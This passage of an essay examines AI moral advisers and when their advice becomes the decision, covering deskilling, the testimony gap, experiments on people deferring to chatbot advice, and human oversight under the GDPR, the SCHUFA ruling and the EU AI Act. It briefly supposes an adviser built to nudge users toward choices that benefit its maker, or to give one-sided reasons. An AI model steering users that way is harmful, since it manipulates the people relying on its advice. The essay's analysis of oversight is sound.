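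Landes and colleagues count Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser as an authority machine, but whether an adviser acts as an authority depends less on its design than on how people use it. Giubilini and Savulescu expected their adviser to make people reflect. For example, it might tell a woman who wants to be more altruistic to give away most of her disposable income, and she might then ask herself how altruistic she wants to be. Landes and colleagues also acknowledge that a question can work as an instruction. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" sounds like an instruction not to order it. Today's chatbots often recommend something, give reasons and answer objections, so one user may obey a reply that another argues with. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that people can gain moral understanding from what others tell them, if the exchange is cooperative and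 does not rely mainly on deference.

Their preference also depends on their goal of moral enhancement, which they define as improving people's motives. An authority machine does little to improve anyone's motives. But the manager who has to decide by noon is trying to avoid treating an employee unjustly, not to become a better person. If a program judged such cases better than she did, Enoch's argument would support following it, even if she learned nothing. Peter might also do better with a machine that told him plainly when a remark was sexist than with one that asked him what he thought sexism was.

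Landes and colleagues also want an inspiration machine to have enough credibility to make people think, but not so much that they accept what it says without thinking. When Rahij jokes that Sonja has used the wrong statistical tests, she laughs and does nothing. When her colleague Billy, an expert in statistics, asks whether she used the right ones, she has good reason to check. Landes and colleagues admit that the right level of credibility is difficult to achieve, partly because people expect digital assistants to make choices easier. Customers may prefer a machine that just gives them an answer.

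### Whether moral skills fade

People who stop practising a skill tend to lose it, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor fears that this could happen to moral judgement, which she calls moral deskilling. Landes and colleagues apply her argument to advisers that recommend actions without explaining them. People might behave well while they followed the recommendations, but if the adviser stopped working, they would be no better at moral decisions than before they had it, and perhaps worse. Most people can manage without being good at reading maps, especially if they learn something more useful instead, but improving at another skill, such as cooking, would not make up for losing the ability to judge right from wrong.

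The evidence that Landes and colleagues cite concerns other skills, and it is mixed. People who habitually use GPS get worse at finding their own way, but professional Go players improved after observing how a Go program chooses its moves. The difference may be that the Go players still had to choose their own moves. If so, a moral adviser could weaken or strengthen its users' judgement, depending on how much of the work it left to them.

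Moral judgement also differs from navigation because people can't hand most of it over to a machine. A father decides dozens of times a day how patient to be with his son, and he has no time to consult anything, so he would presumably keep practising that kind of judgement. He would be more likely to lose his skill at slow, difficult decisions, such as whether to report his brother for drink-driving, because he would take those to the machine. They come up rarely, so he has few chances to practise them anyway.

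Liu and colleagues agree that such an adviser could lead to deskilling, but add that nobody has to accept its advice passively. A user can reject the advice, ignore it or get a second opinion, at least while she still has the skill to judge it.

### The testimony gap

These worries concern the person who takes the advice. Sparrow and Flenady raise one about the adviser. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. In one of his examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that he ought to grab his favourite toy and run. He has said the words, but he doesn't grasp what they commit him to, so he hasn't really made the claim. From this view of assertion, Sparrow and Flenady argue as follows:

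1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for anything.
3. Therefore machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

They call the result a testimony gap, by analogy with the responsibility gap. Sparrow's own explanation of why machines can't be responsible has to do with faces and bodies, but the argument works equally well with any other explanation. The argument is a problem for anyone who wants machines to be advisers only. If a robot should not be a judge because nobody could hold it responsible for a bad verdict, the same objection applies to a robot adviser, because nobody could hold it responsible for bad advice either. Stephan could say that its owners would answer for the advice, but then he would need to explain why they couldn't answer for its verdicts too.

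Sparrow and Flenady accept that people can learn things from machines. They use Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that there is something red nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot isn't describing anything, and she can't blame it if it is wrong. They think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks, so a human has to vouch for an output before it can justify a belief. The person who vouches doesn't need to understand how the machine works. It may be enough that she has seen it work reliably over time and that her peers trust her judgement.

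Someone can vouch for a thermometer or a tumour scanner in this way, but vouching for a machine's moral verdicts is much harder when people disagree about the right answers. Delphi's makers explicitly declined to vouch for it as an adviser. If nobody else did, then on Sparrow and Flenady's view its verdicts gave users no reason to believe anything.

Sparrow and Flenady's argument is more convincing about blame than about belief. If the parrot is right 999 times in 1,000, its squawk is excellent evidence that something is red, whether or not anyone has accepted responsibility for the parrot. They could reply that a listener who relies on this record is herself vouching for the parrot. That is a fair description, but it means that anyone with good evidence of a machine's reliability can vouch for it without needing someone else to do so.

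Someone who takes moral advice from a chatbot still lacks a human adviser who can answer for it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills considers whether a person who trusts moral testimony can pass blame, or demands for justification, back to the speaker. If this is sometimes possible, people who act on a friend's bad advice can refer the person they harmed to the friend as well, but people who act on a chatbot's bad advice can't do this unless the company that runs it has agreed to answer for what it tells people.

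### Reasons that need no one to vouch for them

A simpler reply to Sparrow and Flenady is that good advice often doesn't require anyone to take the adviser's word. Landes and colleagues imagine that Rahij greets Sonja with his usual joke that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. This time it makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij wasn't asserting anything, and he knew nothing about the paper. Landes and colleagues add that she could have learned just as much by mishearing gibberish from a text-to-speech program.

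A machine can help with moral questions in the same way. It could point out something that Sartre's student has left out, just as it could remind Adam of his father's wishes. The student can check this by thinking over the conversation, and if it is true, it is worth considering, whoever or whatever pointed it out. The same goes for an argument, a comparison with another case or an objection he hadn't thought of. He can recognise a good point even though he may lack the machine's skill at finding one.

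However, he can't check everything by thinking. If the machine tells him that most volunteers never reach England, he needs a reason to trust it, and Sparrow and Flenady's demand that someone vouch for it becomes reasonable again. He may also fail to notice what the machine leaves out. Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company. They want advisers to justify every recommendation in detail, which would help, but a detailed justification can still be one-sided. If an army recruiting office supplied the adviser, it could give the student ten sound reasons to enlist and never mention his mother. Some people also can't judge the reasons well enough to benefit from them. Peter, for example, had trouble seeing why a remark was sexist even when others explained it to him.

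A machine with only average moral judgement can still give useful moral advice by offering reasons, because people can use the good ones and discard the bad ones. Stephan imagines a robot with superb moral judgement, but that judgement would matter most if the robot gave verdicts without reasons, and those are the hardest outputs to test or vouch for.

Sparrow and Flenady mention a military use of AI that offers no such reasons. A program produces a list of targets, and soldiers routinely attack them. Although the program only informs the soldiers, who do the killing themselves, a name on a list gives them no reasons to weigh. They have to trust whoever vouches for the list, and that person may not know why the name is on it either.

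## When advice becomes the decision

A hospital can turn a program's advice into an order by telling its nurses to follow it. Advice can also become the decision without an order, if the people who receive it nearly always follow it. A judge who signs whatever her program drafts still has the right to decide the case, but it would be strange to say she is deciding it. Stephan wants machines to advise and humans to decide, so he needs the two roles to stay separate when people work with a machine every day.

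Whether advice has become the decision depends on how it influences people and whether they could realistically have gone against it. Influence alone isn't enough. Advice that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, and a doctor who changes a treatment after talking to a colleague has still chosen the new treatment.

### Trusted less, followed as much

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, soon after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes said yes and sometimes no. Each participant read one of its answers, and some then judged whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 per cent approved of pushing him after reading an argument for the sacrifice,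 and 25 per cent after reading one against it. So for at least 38 in 100 of them, the judgment depended on which answer they read. When the researchers attributed the same advice to a human moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent.

In an interview published by the University of Southern Denmark, one of the researchers said most participants thought they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made without it still differed according to the advice they had read, so they had underestimated its effect.

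*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas rather than ones people hardly ever face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that an online buyer would pay $300.

In their first study, 189 people in the UK considered six such dilemmas, each with a selfish and a generous option. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice for each option. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then used a 100-point slider to mark what should be done. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to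 their answers, although participants rated Shields as more reliable (58 against 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy. A study of 189 people could easily miss a small difference in influence, but Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, also found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers across four studies.

The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants gave their view on a dilemma, tried out an AI that they believed the researchers were evaluating, and then answered the dilemma again while seeing the AI's advice. During the tryout, the AI gave some participants helpful advice and others absurd advice, such as telling someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the quality of the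 helpful adviser at 38 and the absurd one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50.

Both groups then received sensible-sounding advice of the kind used in the first study. Selfish and generous advice pushed answers about 24 points apart among people who had started with the good adviser, and about 29 points apart among those who had started with the absurd one, which had just recommended dancing. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that people discounted the absurd adviser's later advice.

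If people ignore who is advising them, they may be judging the reasons for themselves, as most philosophers who worry about moral deference would like them to do.

### Reasons that add nothing

The third study tested this explanation on 663 people, using only selfish advice. One group read a recommendation with the original reasons. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the text equally long. The last group read a recommendation with ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel unappreciated if sold too cheaply.

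Recommendations with good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than those with no reasons. Together, these two groups moved from an average of 25 to 17 on a scale from −50 to 50, where 50 is the generous option. The recommendation without reasons moved people about seven points towards selfishness, while ridiculous reasons moved them about seven points towards generosity. Landes and colleagues infer that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it. Landes had earlier helped make the case for advisers that inspire people to think instead of telling them what to believe. If his interpretation of the new results is right, adding reasons to a recommendation won't be enough to inspire people to think.

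The laptop example may exaggerate how much people defer, because the reason for taking $300 instead of $200 is obvious. A recommendation without an explanation may have reminded people of a reason they already had. Reasons might matter more when an adviser points out something the person has missed. The effects were also modest, since a shift of seven points on a 100-point scale won't reverse many answers.

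Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found the same pattern with the stranger on the bridge. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 1,269 people read advice with or without an argument, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The table gives the percentage who then said it was right to push the stranger.

| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
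|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77 | 23 |

People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated ChatGPT lower as a moral authority than people who followed the moral adviser rated that adviser. But they found the advice more plausible, although the wording was identical. Krügel and colleagues think this group may have followed the advice first and justified it to themselves afterwards. The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that advice may offer people an easy way out of a dilemma, whoever gives it.

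Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, got a different result. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, and most of the participants heard answers that usually went against common moral opinion. Some heard these answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Others heard them from what they believed was an AI but was actually a researcher playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. The supposed AI influenced people about as much as the six actors did when it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, and less when it didn't.

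This result needs replicating, partly because the measure of conformity is confusing. Venerina and colleagues calculate how far people's answers were from "predicted" answers based on a group that nobody had tried to influence, yet count a smaller distance as more conformity. But their result could still fit the others if reasons mainly help advice overcome people's suspicions. People have little suspicion of advice to take the higher price, but they are very suspicious of advice to do something most people think is wrong, and mentioning the principle of double effect may be enough to reassure them.

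### Three months with a robot

Participants in most of these experiments met their adviser once, for a few minutes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in simulated command exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21.

The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to the reverse, with about four million. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians even if more people died overall, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Sixteen of the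 30 returned to their original answer.

Few cadets said they were simply obeying. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Many returned to their own view as soon as the adviser sent a second message arguing against its first, but this offers limited reassurance because a real adviser would rarely send one. Without that message, half the cadets would have kept an answer that a single recommendation had changed.

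The study can't show how many participants would have changed their minds anyway, because no group answered three times without advice. With only 21 cadets in the human group, it also couldn't detect a moderate difference between robots and people. It does show that months of familiarity don't make people immune to a machine's moral advice.

### What people say they want

People are much more cautious when researchers ask who should make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, described a child who had been hit by a car and would probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but had a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Participants thought it less acceptable for a computer than for a doctor to decide whether to operate, even when they read that the operation had succeeded.

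Bigman and Gray then asked 100 people to choose who should decide. Only four chose the computer. Sixty-four chose the doctor advised by the computer, which is Stephan's arrangement, and 32 chose the doctor alone, rejecting the machine even as an adviser. Bigman and Gray treat this small study as inconclusive, and their other results show how much the answers depend on the question. When people chose between a doctor and a computer that were each right 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent chose the computer. That rose to 72 per cent when the computer was right 95 per cent of the time. But when each participant rated only one of them, the computer with 95 per cent accuracy still scored slightly below the doctor with 75 per cent.

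Few people in 2018 had discussed a moral problem with a capable AI, but people are still wary of AI moral advice now. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies with 2,604 participants, published by Simon Myers and Jim Everett in 2025. Participants expected artificial moral advisers to favour the greater good over individuals, and distrusted advisers that did.

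Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that people are more comfortable with machines that enforce moral rules than with machines that make them. In one of their five experiments, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. They rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average rating was 47 when the job was to apply rules the company had already adopted, and 34 when it was to work out what the rules should be.

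The human did better on both averages, but in the other experiments, where each participant read about either a human or an AI enforcer, participants rated companies with an AI enforcer more highly. They suspected that a human manager might bend the rules for profit, and thought an AI had nothing to gain. They may have been too generous to the AI, since the company that wants the profit also chooses and configures the AI.

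These findings are consistent with the experiments on advice. People can want a doctor to make the decision and still, if they were the doctor, be swayed by whatever a program recommends. The 64 people who chose the advised doctor presumably expected her to stay in charge, but if she is like Krügel's participants, she might not notice when the program's advice was determining her decision.

### Forty-five errors

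Suppose a program recommends whether to grant or refuse 1,000 claims for help with heating bills, and an official reviews every recommendation. The program is wrong in 50 cases, and the official overrules it in five. Even if she is right all five times, 45 errors get through. In the other 995 cases, claimants receive what the program alone would have given them.

However skilled a reviewer is, she can't correct more of the machine's errors than the number of times she disagrees with it. Without opening the files, anyone who knows how many errors it made and how often she disagreed can work out the most errors her review could have corrected.

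However, five departures don't prove that she is careless. If the program had made only five errors and she had corrected them all, her review would have been perfect. The agency therefore needs to estimate the program's error rate independently, for example by having experienced officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing its recommendations.

The agency could also ask the official to record her own view of some claims before she sees the program's. If she disagrees with it on 12 claims out of 200 when she judges first, but on only one out of 200 when she sees its recommendation first, eleven of every twelve disagreements have disappeared. Some may have disappeared because the program was right and she saw why, so the agency would have to check those claims before blaming her. Another method is to insert recommendations that are known to be wrong and count how many she catches,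 much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

In their seminar slides *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" and report that people tend to take advantage of a bot's mistakes instead of correcting them. An official under pressure to save money might overturn the program's mistaken approvals but leave its mistaken refusals alone. A count of how often she overruled the program would not reveal this unless the agency also recorded whether she was overturning approvals or refusals.

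### Where European law draws the line

European lawmakers and regulators have had to decide when a recommendation counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. According to guidelines from the European data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

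In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that it merely informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

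The Court looked at what lenders do with a score, not at what SCHUFA calls it. The same score could therefore be advice at a bank whose staff weigh it against everything else they know, and a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a threshold. The Court worried that if such a score were treated as only advice, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision, so it is unclear how often a bank has to depart from the score before it is only advice.

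The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem by regulating the human reviewer's role. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

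Advisory systems can be high-risk too. The Act's list includes systems that help judges research the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts, so Stephan's robot would fall under these rules even if it only advised the supreme court of an EU country. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as one that advises officers in a war.

A weakness of the oversight rule is that it only requires overseers to be able to reject a recommendation, even if they never do. The official who let 45 errors through might formally comply with it.

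The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It also proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when organisations may rely on automated decisions. The dates in the 2024 text are therefore not a reliable guide to what organisations must do now.

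### Whether a human still decides

No legal definition can settle whether a particular official is deciding, but the experiments and the law suggest what to look for.

The time an official has for each claim is the easiest thing to check. Reviewing 1,000 claims at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, less than a working week. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks. A manager who gives the official one week for all of them has largely decided that she will accept the program's recommendations. She might do more good by examining 100 claims properly and openly leaving the rest to the program.

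She also needs access to reasons, though the experiments suggest that a paragraph of justification may not make her think any harder. The claimant's file and the facts the program relied on are more useful, because she can check whether those facts are true. A good test is whether she can explain why she refused a claim without mentioning the recommendation. But people can invent reasons afterwards, so it would be even better if she sometimes wrote hers down before seeing the program's answer.

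The person making the decision must have real alternatives. A loan officer whose screen offers only "accept" and "refuse" can't lend a smaller amount or ask for a guarantor, because whoever designed the screen ruled those options out. Or suppose a program picks three applicants out of 90 for a flat, and a housing official chooses among the three. She makes the final choice, but unless she can review the other 87 and bring one back, the program has already made most of the decision.

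Officials also need to be able to disagree with the program without much extra work or risk. When Venerina and colleagues put people in front of a human majority, 56 per cent of the answers they gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately. With the AI, fewer than 3 per cent did. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" At work, disagreeing may have serious consequences, because managers back the program. If an official who overrides it must fill in a two-page form and take the blame for any mistake, while one who agrees just clicks a button, most will agree. The agency should keep the form, because claimants benefit from a written explanation, but it could ask for the same explanation in a random sample of cases where the official agreed.

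The last thing to check is what share of the program's errors she catches, which for the heating official was at most one in ten. No particular rate of overriding the advice shows that she is deciding. A doctor who examines every scan carefully may agree with an excellent program 999 times in 1,000, and an official who overrides at random isn't exercising judgement and will make the results worse if the program is usually right.

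The cadets do fairly well on these tests. They had five options, they could explain their answers, and nothing bad happened to the half or so who ignored the adviser. Its advice influenced them heavily, but the decisions were still theirs. The heating official may do much worse, even if she has never felt pressured by the program. If she has two minutes for each claim and can agree by pressing a button but must fill in a form to disagree, her signature makes her answerable for decisions she had little chance to make.
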